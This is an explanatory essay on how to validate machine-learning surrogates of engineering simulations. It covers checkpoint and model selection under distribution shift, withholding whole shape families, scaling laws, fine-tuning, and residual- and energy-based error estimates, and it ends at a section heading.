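When there are too few solved cases for a separate test set, nested cross-validation can replace it. The engineer divides the cases into, for example, five groups and sets one aside. Using the other four, the engineer compares all candidate settings by ordinary cross-validation, trains a model with the best setting, and then measures its error on the group set aside. The engineer repeats this until each group has been the test group once, then averages the five errors to estimate the error of the whole procedure, including the choice of settings. Cawley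 and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that skipping this separation can cause a bias as large as the differences between learning algorithms. They also showed that choosing settings can cause overfitting, because when the validation error is noisy, the settings with the lowest error may suit only those validation cases.

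Nested cross-validation takes a lot of computation for neural networks. With seven candidate settings and five groups at both levels, it requires 5 × (5 × 7 + 1) = 180 training runs. Setinek and colleagues report that a full run of Transolver, one of the stronger surrogates in CarBench, takes about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor with their heatsink data. At that rate, 180 runs would take more than three months.

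### How much the choice of checkpoint matters

In *PhysGuard*, Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared the checkpoint with the lowest validation error to the final checkpoint in 36 training runs. Each run took a surrogate already trained on simulations and trained it further on laboratory measurements of a flow. The runs covered every combination of three flows, four kinds of surrogate and three established training methods. Each run had 4,000 updates and a validation check every 80, which gave 50 checkpoints to choose from. The last column below gives the reduction in test error from using the selected checkpoint instead of the final one.

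| Flow | Training samples (approximate) | Chosen checkpoint, as a share of the run | Reduction in test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | 5,000 | 4–68% | 0.6–18.8% |
| Controlled cylinder | 9,500 | 82–98% | at most 0.5% |
| Turbulent combustion | 59,000 | 86–98% | at most 0.2% |

The choice of checkpoint mattered on only one of the three flows, and there mostly for certain surrogates. The gain was largest for a convolutional surrogate under ordinary training, whose error was 0.061 at the end of training and 0.050 at the chosen checkpoint. That difference is nearly 20 times the standard deviation across random seeds. For two other surrogates on the same flow, also under ordinary training, the gain was smaller than that standard deviation.

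The amount of data probably explains part of the pattern. Each update used four samples, so a full run used 16,000. This was about three passes through the cylinder data but about a quarter of a pass through the combustion data, where the surrogates had little chance to memorise anything. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because one surrogate reached its lowest validation error on the cylinder flow after 640 samples, well within the first pass.

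These runs used measurements instead of solver results, and a single random seed. Zhou and colleagues also caution that the runs do not show what would happen with longer training. The combustion runs in particular might have overfitted later.

The checkpoint with the best validation score can be less accurate by other measures. On the cylinder flow, further training reduced the convolutional surrogate's overall error from 0.072 to 0.050 at the chosen checkpoint, but its error in the large-scale flow patterns rose by 15%. An engineer who needed those patterns would have had to include their error in the validation score.

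Some researchers choose a checkpoint by the gap between the curves as well as by the validation error. Nasrollahi and Orak tried the score

J = V + μ · max(0, V − T)

where V is the validation error, T is the training error and μ sets the penalty on the gap. They compared it with the plain validation error for six surrogates of the steel tower. Five kept the same checkpoint. The sixth moved from epoch 299 to epoch 295, and its displacement error changed from 4.54% to 4.53%.

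They also explain why the two rules often agree. If the training error is a constant fraction c of the validation error, then J = [1 + μ(1 − c)]V, which is lowest where V is lowest. When the rules disagree, the penalty can favour the less accurate model. With μ = 0.5, a model with a validation error of 0.10 and a training error of 0.08 scores 0.11. A model with errors of 0.09 and 0.03 scores 0.12, so the rule selects the first model, although the second is more accurate on new cases. Their comparison used one training seed and ten test designs, so it can't rule out that the penalty helps elsewhere.

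### When validation cases resemble the training cases

Engineers who will use a surrogate only within its design space can choose it using a random validation set, for the same reason they can test it on a random test set. The choice is harder for those who expect new conditions, because the most accurate model within the training range may not be the most accurate outside it.

The stiffening spring, with F = x + 0.1x³, shows how this happens. Suppose an engineer is choosing between two surrogates, the earlier straight line fitted between 0 and 1 and the curve 0.97x + 0.1x³, which has the right form but a slightly low linear coefficient. Between 0 and 1, the relative L2 error is 1.9% for the line and 2.8% for the curve, so an engineer who validates only in that range would choose the line. At x = 3, however, the line is 43% too low, while the curve is only 1.6% too low.

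The least-squares example suggests a more general reason. Training inputs hardly vary in the low-curvature directions, so even a large weight error there has little effect on the validation error. After full training, the component with λ = 0.01 adds only 0.01 to the squared error. If the inputs in use vary ten times as widely in that direction, the same weight error adds 1.0, an increase that a validation set from the old conditions would not reveal.

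### SIMSHIFT: choosing a model without solver results from the new conditions

SIMSHIFT is the most direct test of this problem on engineering simulations. Setinek and colleagues simulated a metal slab passing between rollers, a punch bending a sheet into a W shape, the stresses in an electric motor's rotor at bursting speed, and the air and heat flow around a heatsink. They divided each set of simulations by the value of one important parameter, such as sheet thickness. A surrogate was given full solver results for one part of the parameter's range but only the inputs for the other part. Similarly, an engineer who plans to move to thicker sheets knows the new thicknesses but not the stresses.

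The team tried four training methods that use these extra inputs. Each adds a penalty for representing the old and new inputs differently inside the model, so that what the model learned in the old conditions is more likely to carry over to the new ones. If the penalty's weight is too small, it has no effect, and if it is too large, it can remove information that the prediction needs. The team tried seven weights for each method, from 0.1 down to 0.0000001, and repeated every run with four random seeds. Including the runs without a penalty, there were 1,508 training runs.

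They then had to choose among the weights, and compared three ways of doing so that need no solver results from the new conditions:

- **Source validation** picks the model with the lowest error on validation cases from the old conditions.
- **Importance-weighted validation** uses the same cases but counts each error β(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x) times, where p_new and p_old are the probabilities of the input x in the new and old conditions. A case that is twice as common in the new conditions counts double.
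- **Deep embedded validation** calculates similar weights from the model's internal representation of each case, with a correction to reduce the noise in the estimate.

The weighting relies on an identity:

E_new[error] = E_old[β(x) · error]

This holds if the solver gives the same result for the same input in both conditions and every input that occurs in the new conditions can also occur in the old ones. SIMSHIFT does not meet the second requirement because its old and new parameter ranges do not overlap. No validation case comes from the new range, so weighting can at most favour cases near the border.

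For comparison, the team also picked the model with the lowest error on the new conditions. This gives the best possible choice among the trained models, but an engineer could not make it without solver results for those conditions. The table shows how much higher the error was with the other choices, at the medium of three difficulty levels. For each process, it covers the surrogate with the lowest attainable error and averages over the four training methods. Error is measured as the root-mean-square over all fields after rescaling.

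| Process | Parameter that changes | Surrogate | Lowest possible error | Excess with source validation | Excess with importance weighting | Excess with deep embedded validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | Reduction in slab thickness | GraphSAGE | 0.203 | 158% | 52% | 421% |
| Sheet forming | Sheet thickness | Transolver | 0.054 | 78% | 6% | 53% |
| Electric motor | One rotor parameter | Transolver | 0.046 | 15% | 10% | 22% |
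| Heatsink | Number of fins | PointNet | 0.364 | 10% | 5% | 11% |

Importance weighting came closest on all four processes, even though its main assumption fails. It was not reliably better in individual cases: for PointNet on hot rolling, one training method had an error of 0.568 when importance weighting was used to select the model and 0.261 when source validation was used. Setinek and colleagues conclude that no selection method is consistently best, and that choosing the model well arguably matters as much as the special training.

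Error on the old conditions did not reveal the worst failures. In hot rolling, GraphSAGE models trained with CMD, one of the methods, had a stress error of about 2.5 megapascals on the old conditions, whether the team chose them by source validation or by error on the new conditions. On the new conditions, the models chosen by source validation had an average error of 95 megapascals, compared with 14 for those chosen by error on the new conditions. The standard deviation across the four seeds was 97 megapascals, because source validation picked a very poor model for some seeds and an acceptable one for others. Training without any penalty gave an error of 16 megapascals, so it would have been the better option here for an engineer relying on source validation.

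A larger change in conditions did not always make it harder to choose a model. The change was scored by how easily a classifier could tell old solver results from new ones, with 2 meaning perfect separation. Hot rolling and the heatsink both scored about 1.77, but choosing a poor model worsened results far more for hot rolling.

The benchmark's main results table lists only the best combination of training method and selection method for each surrogate, apparently chosen by comparing errors on the new conditions. For GraphSAGE on hot rolling, that combination is within about 2% of the best possible choice, but an engineer would not have known to use it.

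The reported improvement over ordinary training also looks too large. For PointNet on the heatsink, the special training lowers the average error over all fields in the old conditions by about a quarter, but the velocity and temperature errors barely change and the pressure error rises. The two averages were probably computed differently. This does not affect the table above, which compares only models trained with a penalty.

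Even a perfect choice of model can leave a large error. For hot rolling, the best GraphSAGE model had an error of 0.020 in the old conditions and 0.195 in the new ones, but for the motor, the best Transolver model was about equally accurate in both.

### A validation set from the new conditions

An engineer can avoid much of this guesswork by running the solver on some cases from the new conditions and choosing the model with the lowest error on them. The number of cases needed depends on how small a difference in error the engineer needs to detect. If a surrogate's error typically varies from case to case by half its average, the average over ten cases has a standard error of about 16% of its value. Ten cases are therefore enough to reject a model whose error is five times too large, as happened in hot rolling, but usually too few to detect the 10% differences on the motor.

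The computing time for these cases varies widely. One hot-rolling simulation took Setinek and colleagues about 25 seconds on a single processor core, so 100 new cases would take about 42 minutes. At the average computing time per car in DrivAerNet++, 100 new cars would take more than 36,000 processor hours.

Cases from the new conditions that are used for validation also can't be used for training, where they might have reduced the error in those conditions directly. The engineer needs further cases from the new conditions for the final test, because the lowest validation score is biased here as well. The choice of model applies only to the change that the validation cases represent, so a validation set of thicker sheets gives little evidence of how a model will perform with a new lubricant.

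Another option, which needs no new solver runs, is to validate on the edge of the existing data. An engineer moving to thicker sheets can train on the thinner sheets already solved, validate on the thickest ones, and then train the final model on all of them with the chosen settings. In the spring example, a line fitted between 0 and 0.7 has an error of 3.9% between 0.7 and 1, and the curve 0.97x + 0.1x³ has an error of 2.8%, so the engineer would correctly choose the curve. This method works only if the change from the middle of the data to its edge resembles the change from the old conditions to the new ones.

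## The case for holding out whole families of shapes

Engineers often want a surrogate to predict a design unlike any they have simulated. A carmaker with thousands of simulated variants of a saloon may next develop a van, and the surrogate's error on new saloon variants is a poor guide to its error on the van. Some researchers therefore withhold entire base shapes from training, together with all their variants. Sharpe and colleagues argue that withholding only some variants of a known shape tests interpolation.

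PhysicsX's *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics* (2026) argues at length for holding out whole families of shapes. The company supplies engineering firms with pre-trained surrogates, so it needs them to work on whatever car a customer brings. Its researchers searched the official random split of DrivAerNet++ for the training car and test car that differed most from each other. Even that pair had nearly identical proportions and differed mainly in details such as the slope of the bonnet and the angle of the windscreen.

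### Building a family split

A family split has to keep the test families out of the validation set as well as the training set. Otherwise an engineer would choose the model that does best on a family that is supposed to be new.

The engineer also has to decide how broad a family is. Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, trained a surrogate on 254,909 simulations of conventional airfoils (wing cross-sections). They kept all the simulations of any one airfoil in the same set. The average error in the lift coefficient was 0.027 on unseen conventional airfoils. It rose to 0.495 on natural-laminar-flow airfoils, which designers shape to keep the air near the surface smooth for longer. That error is nearly 19 times as large and about 88% of the average lift, so the surrogate did little better than predicting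 zero lift would have.

The simulations of both types used the same turbulence model and the same range of speeds and angles. The grid had 304 points around each new airfoil instead of 292, which may have contributed a little to the failure. Splitting the data by individual airfoil is stricter than splitting the simulations at random, but it did not reveal this failure.

When there are only a few families, an engineer can cross-validate by family, withholding each one in turn, training on the rest, and reporting a separate error for each withheld family.

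Some datasets have no families of shapes because every design comes from the same continuous parameters. Researchers often split these datasets by training on the centre of a parameter's range and testing on its edges. *Geometry Matters* (Rabeh, Herron and colleagues, 2025) does this for flow around obstacles in a box with a sliding lid. It splits the cases by Reynolds number, which combines speed, size and viscosity and largely determines how turbulent a flow is. The models train on the middle 80% of the range and are tested on the top and bottom 10%. This withholds a flow condition, but the same method works for a dimension of a shape.

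All eleven models became much less accurate at the edges of the range. The accuracy scale is logarithmic, running from 0 for a mean squared error of 1 to 100 for an error of one millionth. The most accurate model scored 68 on a random split and 23 on the edges, where its mean squared error was several hundred times larger. Adding training cases from the middle of the range barely helped.

With many parameters it is less obvious where the edge is. Liu, Shen and Li (2026), in *Physical-state supervision for design-only Gaussian process surrogates of implosion simulations*, worked with 1,987 simulated fusion capsules, each described by 20 parameters. They measured how far each design lies from the centre as

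r = √( (1/20) Σ ((xⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ)² )

where xⱼ is one parameter, mⱼ is its median and sⱼ is its interquartile range (the width of the middle half of its values). They trained on designs from the 60% with the smallest r, tested on the 20% with the largest, and left out the designs in between to keep the two sets apart.

This test was barely harder than a random split. A basic Gaussian process had a mean squared error of 0.199 on the edge and 0.204 on a random split. The recommended version had errors of 0.093 on the edge and 0.081 on a random split.

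The number of parameters probably explains much of this. If a design has one uniformly distributed parameter, the test region starts a third farther from the centre than the training region ends. With 20 independent uniform parameters, it starts only about 5% farther out, because r averages over all of them and most designs have similar values of r. An engineer whose design has many parameters can make the test harder by withholding the extremes of one influential parameter, as SIMSHIFT does with sheet thickness.

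### Measuring the distance to the nearest training shape

A distance between shapes lets an engineer check how new the withheld designs really are. The usual choice is the chamfer distance, which compares points spread over two surfaces. For point sets A and B, Nerrise and colleagues define it as

d(A, B) = ½ [ average over a in A of the distance to the nearest b + average over b in B of the distance to the nearest a ]

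They first align the cars, centre them and scale them all to the same length. The novelty of a design is then its distance to the closest shape in the training set:

D(g) = min d(g, g′) over all training shapes g′

An engineer can compute D for a new design without running the solver, before deciding whether to trust the surrogate. PhysicsX plotted pressure error against D for three car datasets and found that error was generally larger for cars farther from the training set.

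The chamfer distance is an average over the surface, so a small part has little effect on it, even if it strongly affects the flow. Adding a lip 5 cm high along the rear edge of a car, over 1% of the surface, changes the distance by at most about 0.5 mm. Moving the doors outwards by 1 cm, over 20% of the surface, changes it by about 2 mm. The lip may still affect the flow more, because it can move the line where the air separates from the body.

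PhysicsX tested a surrogate trained on estates from SHIFT-SUV, a public dataset of sport utility vehicles with two base shapes, an estate and a fastback. By chamfer distance, the fastbacks were no farther from the training set than unseen estates were, but the pressure error was almost twice as large. The company then kept only 100 fastbacks whose modifications did not match those of any training estate. These were more clearly separated from the training set by distance, and the error stayed about the same. PhysicsX concludes that the chamfer distance misses some of the design changes that affect airflow.

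Sharpe and colleagues use the Vendi score to measure how varied a whole dataset is, because distances between individual shapes don't measure this. The score is an effective number of distinct shapes, ranging from 1 for a set of identical shapes to n for a set of n completely different ones. Each of the seven shape families in AeroZoo scored at least 1.9 times as high as the more varied of the car datasets used for comparison.

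### Unseen cars in three datasets

In its main experiment, PhysicsX trained the same kind of surrogate, a version of Transolver with about 28 million parameters, separately on two public datasets and its own PXNetCar. For PXNetCar, it collected 260 car models, from small hatchbacks to off-road trucks, and made about 100 variants of each. It then tested each surrogate on unseen variants of the base shapes in its training set and on cars from other base shapes, measuring the relative L2 error in surface pressure.

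| Dataset | Training cars | Withheld cars | Pressure error, known base shapes | Pressure error, withheld base shapes | Drag rank correlation, known | Drag rank correlation, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT-SUV | 898 estates | 995 fastbacks | 5.2% | 9.6% | 0.973 | 0.835 |
| DrivAerNet++ | 6,059 notchbacks and fastbacks | 1,385 estates | 13.5% | 19.9% | 0.935 | 0.691 |
| PXNetCar | 18,804 variants of 248 cars | 1,212 variants of 12 cars | 15.1% | 39.1% | 0.810 | 0.767 |

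The pressure error rose by a factor of 1.8 on SHIFT-SUV, 1.5 on DrivAerNet++ and 2.6 on PXNetCar. The drag ranking worsened most on DrivAerNet++, where the pressure error rose least, and only slightly on PXNetCar. For the withheld PXNetCar cars, the surrogate ranked variants of one car more reliably than unrelated cars, which would help a team refining a single new car.

PhysicsX has a commercial interest in these results. It concludes that public datasets are too narrow for a general surrogate, and it trains the models it supplies on a broader dataset that it owns. Outsiders can repeat two of the three tests, but not the one with the largest rise in error, because PXNetCar is proprietary. Elrefaie and colleagues independently ran almost the same test as PhysicsX on DrivAerNet++. Their two surrogates, trained on notchbacks and fastbacks, had errors of 24% and 22% on estates, slightly higher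 than PhysicsX's 20%.

The known and withheld test sets also contain different cars, so some of the rise in error could come from the withheld cars being harder to predict, even for a surrogate trained on them. Testing two surrogates on the same cases, one trained with the family and one without it, avoids this problem. Sharpe and colleagues did this and found that withholding a shape family barely changed the error in AeroZoo.

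### Unseen body types and unseen obstacles

CarBench includes a wider set of tests on unseen body types. Elrefaie and colleagues trained Transolver and Transolver++ on every choice of one or two of the three body types in DrivAerNet++ and tested the models on the remaining types. For comparison, the two models' errors on the random split were 0.150 and 0.157.

| Body types in training | Training cars | Body types in the test | Transolver error | Transolver++ error |
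|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estateback, fastback | 5,374 | Notchback | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| Fastback, notchback | 5,388 | Estateback | 0.239 | 0.218 |
| Fastback | 4,265 | Estateback, notchback | 0.254 | 0.245 |
| Estateback | 1,108 | Fastback, notchback | 0.398 | 0.419 |
| Notchback | 1,122 | Estateback, fastback | 0.430 | 0.448 |
| Estateback, notchback | 2,231 | Fastback | 0.489 | 0.499 |

The surrogate was only slightly less accurate on unseen notchbacks, but its error on unseen fastbacks was more than three times its error on the random split. An engineer who had withheld only notchbacks would have concluded that the surrogate works well on new body types.

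Elrefaie and colleagues warn that their data can't show that fastbacks are the most useful cars to train on. Fastbacks make up about two thirds of the dataset, so every training set that includes them is also large. The number and variety of cars change together from row to row, and no two rows have the same test set. The researchers suggest separating the two effects by training on equal numbers of cars from different body types and testing on the same withheld notchbacks.

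In *ChannelFlow-Tools*, Kavane, Schröder and colleagues (2025) ran a leave-one-family-out test with simpler shapes. They simulated 450 flows through a channel containing a cone, cuboid, cylinder, sphere, torus or wedge, and trained three kinds of surrogate on five of the shapes at a time. They measured the error mainly around the obstacle and in its wake, because the flow elsewhere in the channel is smooth and easy to predict. In all 18 combinations of surrogate and withheld shape, the error was higher than the surrogate's reference error on familiar shapes.

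The error on a single withheld shape could exceed the reference error simply because that shape's wake is hard to predict. That is unlikely to explain all six, as long as the reference cases include all six shapes, because some of them should then be easier than average. The size of the effect is less certain, because each surrogate was trained only once per split and the smallest error on a withheld shape, for the sphere, comes from eight test cases. The surrogates were also still improving when the team increased the training set from 200 to 300 flows, so part of their difficulty may come from the small amount of data.

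### Whether more varied data will close the gap

These results could mean that the surrogates have seen too few shapes, and that a large enough collection of cars would leave little that is new. PhysicsX tested this by setting aside 55 base cars, with about 30 variants of each, and training on randomly chosen groups of the others. The training sets ranged from 500 to about 16,000 cases, and the company repeated the experiment with ten different groups of cars at each size.

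The error on the unseen cars fell steadily and fitted a power law, in which n is the number of training cases:

pressure error ∝ n^(−0.168)

Under this law, doubling the data reduces the pressure error by 11%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.168), or about 62 times the data. Starting from 16,000 cases, that means about a million simulations. The company reports running hundreds of simulations a day, and at 500 a day a million would take more than five years. Halving the error takes 44 times the data for drag, where the exponent was 0.183, and about 415 times for wall friction, where it was 0.115. These multiples are sensitive to the fitted exponent. If the exponent for pressure were 0.15 instead of 0.168, halving the error would take about 100 times the data.

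PhysicsX gives an average drag-coefficient error of about 0.005 as an example of a useful accuracy, and hopes to reach it with around 100,000 designs. Its surrogate had an error of 0.032 on the 12 withheld PXNetCar cars after training on 18,804 cases. At the measured exponent, 100,000 cases would reduce this only to about 0.024. To reach 0.005, the error would have to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of cases, which requires an exponent about six times the measured one. The company acknowledges that it needs to improve the exponents, so its plan depends on better methods as well as more data.

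Adding training cases from a single family seems to reduce error at a similar rate. On DrivAerML, a set of 500 variants of one saloon, Sharpe and colleagues found that each doubling of the training cases, up to 400, lowered Transolver's pressure error by about 12%. Increasing the model from 20 million to 354 million parameters changed the error by less than 3%. The test cars were also variants of that saloon, so these results apply to accuracy on a known family.

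The power law also doesn't separate the value of a new base shape from the value of another variant, because whenever PhysicsX added a base car to the training set, it added all the variants of that car. If the variants contribute little, the company could reduce the error with far fewer simulations by solving only a few variants of each new car.

Pochinapeddi and colleagues tested a similar choice by comparing two ways to use 1,000 simulations of the new type of airfoil. One covered roughly 80 airfoils at about 13 flow conditions each, and the other covered 851 airfoils at one or two conditions each. Using more airfoils reduced the lift error by 9%. But 10,000 simulations of only 777 airfoils gave an error 15% lower than the 851-airfoil set did, so simulating more conditions per airfoil also helped.

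Training on a greater variety of shapes does not always reduce the error on a particular new family. In the CarBench results, the Transolver model trained only on estatebacks had an average error of 0.398 on a test set that was 79% fastbacks and 21% notchbacks. Its error on the notchbacks was presumably at least 0.150, the error of a model trained on all three types, which would make its error on the fastbacks at most about 0.46. The model trained on estatebacks and notchbacks had an error of 0.489 on the same fastbacks. Adding a second body type and doubling the number of cars therefore did not reduce the error on the third type, at least in these single training runs. Transolver++ shows the same pattern.

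Combining datasets had a small benefit. PhysicsX trained one surrogate on all three of its datasets and labelled each case with its source, because a surrogate trained on one solver's results did badly on another's. On the withheld base shapes, the drag rank correlation rose from 0.835 to 0.855 for SHIFT-SUV, from 0.691 to 0.737 for DrivAerNet++ and from 0.767 to 0.812 for PXNetCar. Pressure predictions became slightly less accurate.

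### Pretraining and a few simulations of the new design

To prepare a surrogate for a new family of shapes, an engineer can pretrain it on a large existing dataset and then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a small number of simulations of the new design. PhysicsX expects customers to use its surrogates this way, but its study measures only predictions made without fine-tuning.

Pochinapeddi and colleagues measured how many simulations pretraining saves. After fine-tuning on 1,000 simulations of the new airfoils, the pretrained surrogate was as accurate as one trained from scratch on about 3,250. The relative benefit shrank with more data. With 5,000 simulations, the pretrained surrogate matched one trained from scratch on 1.6 times as many, and with all 36,412 the two surrogates were almost equally accurate, with lift errors of 0.0262 and 0.0266.

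They also tested what carries over from the old airfoils to the new ones. Adjusting only the output layer and a few scaling factors was no better than training from scratch, so the new airfoils were not just rescaled versions of the old ones. They then froze all the pretrained parameters and added a small trainable module, about 5% of the surrogate's size, which recovered 83% of the benefit of full fine-tuning. The same module on a frozen network with random parameters had nearly three times the error, so the pretrained surrogate had learned something about airflow that was useful for both types of airfoil.

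Pretraining is worthwhile mainly when the large dataset already exists or many teams will share it. At a budget of 1,000 simulations, it saved about 2,250 simulations, while the pretraining set contained 254,909. An organisation that generated such a dataset only for pretraining would need to use it on more than 100 new families to save as many simulations as it had run.

Pretraining on a single car was less successful. Nerrise and colleagues took five surrogates trained on 436 of the DrivAerML saloons and fine-tuned each on ten simulations from each of four other datasets. They compared the errors in pressure and wall friction with those of the same surrogates trained from scratch on the same ten simulations. Fine-tuning was more accurate in only 17 of the 40 comparisons. It helped no more often on SHIFT-SUV, whose vehicles are relatively close to the saloons in chamfer distance, than on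 a dataset of simplified car-like blocks, which are farther away.

These datasets also differ from DrivAerML in solver, scale and flow conditions, whereas the two types of airfoil shared a turbulence model. The airfoil surrogate was also trained on far more cases and shapes. Any of these differences could explain why pretraining helped more with the airfoils. Sharpe and colleagues cite another study in which pretraining on a more varied pool of flow datasets gave better results on new datasets.

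In the car experiments, the ten new simulations mattered much more than the pretraining. Transolver's pressure error on DrivAerNet++ cars fell from 1.02 to 0.197 after fine-tuning on ten of those cars, and training from scratch on the same ten gave 0.215. If a team will simulate a few versions of its new car anyway, it can make the test match that plan by returning ten cases from the withheld family to the training set and testing on the rest.

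Fine-tuning can also make a surrogate less accurate on the designs it was originally trained on. In the same experiment, Transolver's error on the original saloon rose from 0.042 to 0.350. Nerrise and colleagues reduced the error to 0.096 by mixing simulations of the saloon into the fine-tuning, giving more weight to those closest in shape to the new cars. A team that wants to use one surrogate for old and new designs has to repeat the earlier tests after every fine-tuning.

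### Designs that no withheld family represents

Critics can object that withholding whole families only postpones the problem, because the next car may differ from the withheld families as much as they differ from the training set. The argument for random splits depends on test cases coming from the same distribution as the designs the model will be used on, and nobody can sample from cars that do not exist yet.

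The statistical answer is to treat the base shapes as the sample. A company's next car usually resembles the range of cars it has already developed. If it is like a random draw from that range, the average error on randomly withheld base shapes is an unbiased estimate of the error to expect on the next one. The sample size is then the number of base shapes, so the 1,212 withheld PXNetCar cases count as a sample of only 12 cars. For the same reason, Pochinapeddi and colleagues resampled whole airfoils to compute their uncertainty intervals. Resampling individual simulations would have made the interval for their main comparison about 20% too narrow.

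Three families are far too few to predict the error on a new one. When CarBench withheld one body type at a time, Transolver's errors were 0.173, 0.239 and 0.489 (mean 0.30, standard deviation 0.17). If these were a random sample from a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the error on a fourth body type would extend from zero to about 1.1, so the surrogate could do worse than predicting zero everywhere. With 55 families and the same spread, the average would be precise to about ±0.05, but the interval for the next family would still be about ±0.34. The spread between families therefore matters to an engineer as much as the average, and testing more families does not reduce it.

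Sampling arguments do not cover a design that breaks with everything a company has made, such as a saloon maker's first lorry. Nerrise and colleagues prove a bound that could in principle apply even then:

|R_new − R_old| ≤ L · D + δ

R_new and R_old are the average errors on the new and old designs, and D is the average chamfer distance between the two groups when each new shape is paired with old ones as closely as possible. L is the fastest rate at which the surrogate's error can change with distance, and δ covers differences in solver, mesh and flow conditions. If L and δ were known and small, closeness to the old designs would be enough, whether or not anyone had tested the right family.

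An engineer can estimate L only from families already simulated. SHIFT-SUV shows that L can be large. The fastbacks came from the same solver as the estates and were about as close to the training set as the unseen estates, yet the pressure error on them was almost twice as large.

A family split is therefore more useful for rejecting a surrogate than for approving one. An error of 39% on 12 ordinary cars is reason enough not to rely on the surrogate's pressures for any new car. A low error on the same 12 would support using it for similar cars, but would be weak evidence of its accuracy on a lorry.

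## The case for checking every prediction by its equation residual and an error band

An average test error describes a large set of past cases, but an engineer usually has to decide about one new design. Even the best surrogate in CarBench is more accurate on some cars than on others, and its average error doesn't show how accurate it will be on the next car. Withholding whole families of shapes from training makes the average more realistic for new designs, but it still doesn't show the error on any particular one.

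Some researchers therefore want every prediction to come with its own error estimate, computed without running the solver. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the example of a surrogate that predicts a product lifetime of 1,000 hours. That prediction means something different if the uncertainty is 500 hours rather than one hour.

An engineer can estimate the error in a surrogate's prediction by substituting the predicted field into the governing equations and measuring how far it is from satisfying them, or by using the surrogate's errors on earlier cases to draw a band around the new prediction. Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026) combine the two methods in *NeuroForge*. They call a surrogate self-auditing if it can rank its predictions by probable error, supply a calibrated error band and identify which predictions to reject. The engineer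 can then run the solver on the rejected cases.

### The residual of a chain of springs

Suppose three masses stand in a row between two walls, with four identical springs joining them to each other and to the walls. Each spring stretches by 1 millimetre per newton, and a force of 1 newton pushes each mass to the right. If uᵢ is the displacement of mass i in millimetres, and the walls do not move, the net force on mass i is

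rᵢ = 1 + (uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ) − (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

At rest, the net force on every mass is zero. Solving the three equations gives displacements of 1.5, 2 and 1.5 millimetres.

A finite-element code solves equations of the same kind for many more points. Engineers write them as Ku = F, where F contains the applied forces and the stiffness matrix K describes how strongly each point resists being moved relative to its neighbours. The equation residual of a prediction u is

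r = F − Ku

which is the force left unbalanced at each point. Computing it takes one matrix multiplication, whereas finding the solution means solving all the equations together.

The table compares two predictions for the chain. The size of an error or residual is the square root of the sum of its squared components. The last row is explained below.

| | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|
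| Displacements | 1.40, 2.00, 1.50 | 1.35, 1.80, 1.35 |
| Errors | −0.10, 0, 0 | −0.15, −0.20, −0.15 |
| Size of the error | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Residual | 0.2, −0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Size of the residual | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Energy above the solution's | 0.010 | 0.025 |

Only the exact solution has a residual of zero. Both predictions have nonzero residuals, so both are wrong, but prediction B has the smaller residual and nearly three times the error. Misplacing a single mass stretches the spring on one side and compresses the spring on the other, which leaves a large unbalanced force. Prediction B misplaces all three masses in the same direction, so the springs between them change little in length.

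In a flow, the residual measures how far each cell is from conserving mass and momentum. For simulations that advance in time, *ANCHOR* (2025) computes a residual during the run to estimate how much error the surrogate has built up.

### Where the energy measures the error exactly

In linear elasticity, an engineer can avoid this problem by computing the potential energy of the predicted displacements:

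Π(u) = ½ uᵀKu − Fᵀu

The first term is the energy stored in the springs and the second is the work done by the applied forces. Cao and Song (2026), in *The norm, not the labels*, restate a classical identity for it, in which u* is the solver's solution:

Π(u) − Π(u*) = ½ (u − u*)ᵀK(u − u*)

The difference Π(u) − Π(u*) equals ½(u − u*)ᵀK(u − u*), which is half the squared error of the prediction u in the energy norm and also the elastic energy of the stress error. Substituting F = Ku* into the formula for Π gives Π(u) = ½uᵀKu − u*ᵀKu and Π(u*) = −½u*ᵀKu*, and subtracting the second from the first gives this identity. The prediction must be admissible, meaning that it leaves the fixed points where they are.

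The chain's energy is −2.5 at the solution, −2.49 for prediction A and −2.475 for prediction B. The excess is 0.010 for A and 0.025 for B, so comparing energies correctly shows that B is the worse prediction.

An engineer without the solution does not know Π(u*) and cannot compute the excess. The engineer can still compare two predictions for the same part and load, because Π(u*) cancels and the prediction with the lower energy has the smaller energy-norm error. Any prediction can be compared with zero displacement everywhere, which has zero energy. A prediction with positive energy therefore has a larger energy-norm error than predicting that the part does not deform.

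Cao and Song tried this zero test on surrogates for solid blocks with spherical cavities. It flagged 340 of 8,232 predictions from one surrogate and 237 of 8,232 from another, and these were exactly the predictions that were worse than a prediction of zero. The test catches only gross failures. The first surrogate's median prediction on a similar set of blocks passed with an energy-norm error of about 50%. The test also needs K and F, and assembling them took longer than the surrogate's prediction.

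The same quantities give a scale factor, c = Fᵀu / uᵀKu, for correcting a prediction u. Multiplying u by c gives the lowest energy of any rescaling and never increases the energy-norm error. Prediction B is the solution multiplied by 0.9, so this correction recovers the solution exactly. In one of Cao and Song's examples, multiplying by 0.78 reduced the displacement error from 22% to 4.5%.

To get an upper limit on the error, an engineer needs a set of internal forces that balances the loads. Any such set gives a valid limit, and a set closer to the true forces gives a tighter one. In the chain, spring forces of 1.6, 0.6, −0.4 and −1.4 newtons balance the loads, although the true forces are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The displacements in prediction A imply forces of 1.4, 0.6, −0.5 and −1.5. Half the sum of the squared differences between the balanced forces and A's forces is 0.03, which is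 above A's true excess energy of 0.01.

Guo and Haghighat (2020) apply this limit to neural networks in *Energy-based error bound of physics-informed neural network solutions in elasticity*. Constructing balanced stresses from an ordinary finite-element solution takes a lot of computation, so they use a network that predicts stresses as well as displacements. Its stresses balance the loads only approximately, so the limit is also approximate.

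### Why a small residual can hide a large error

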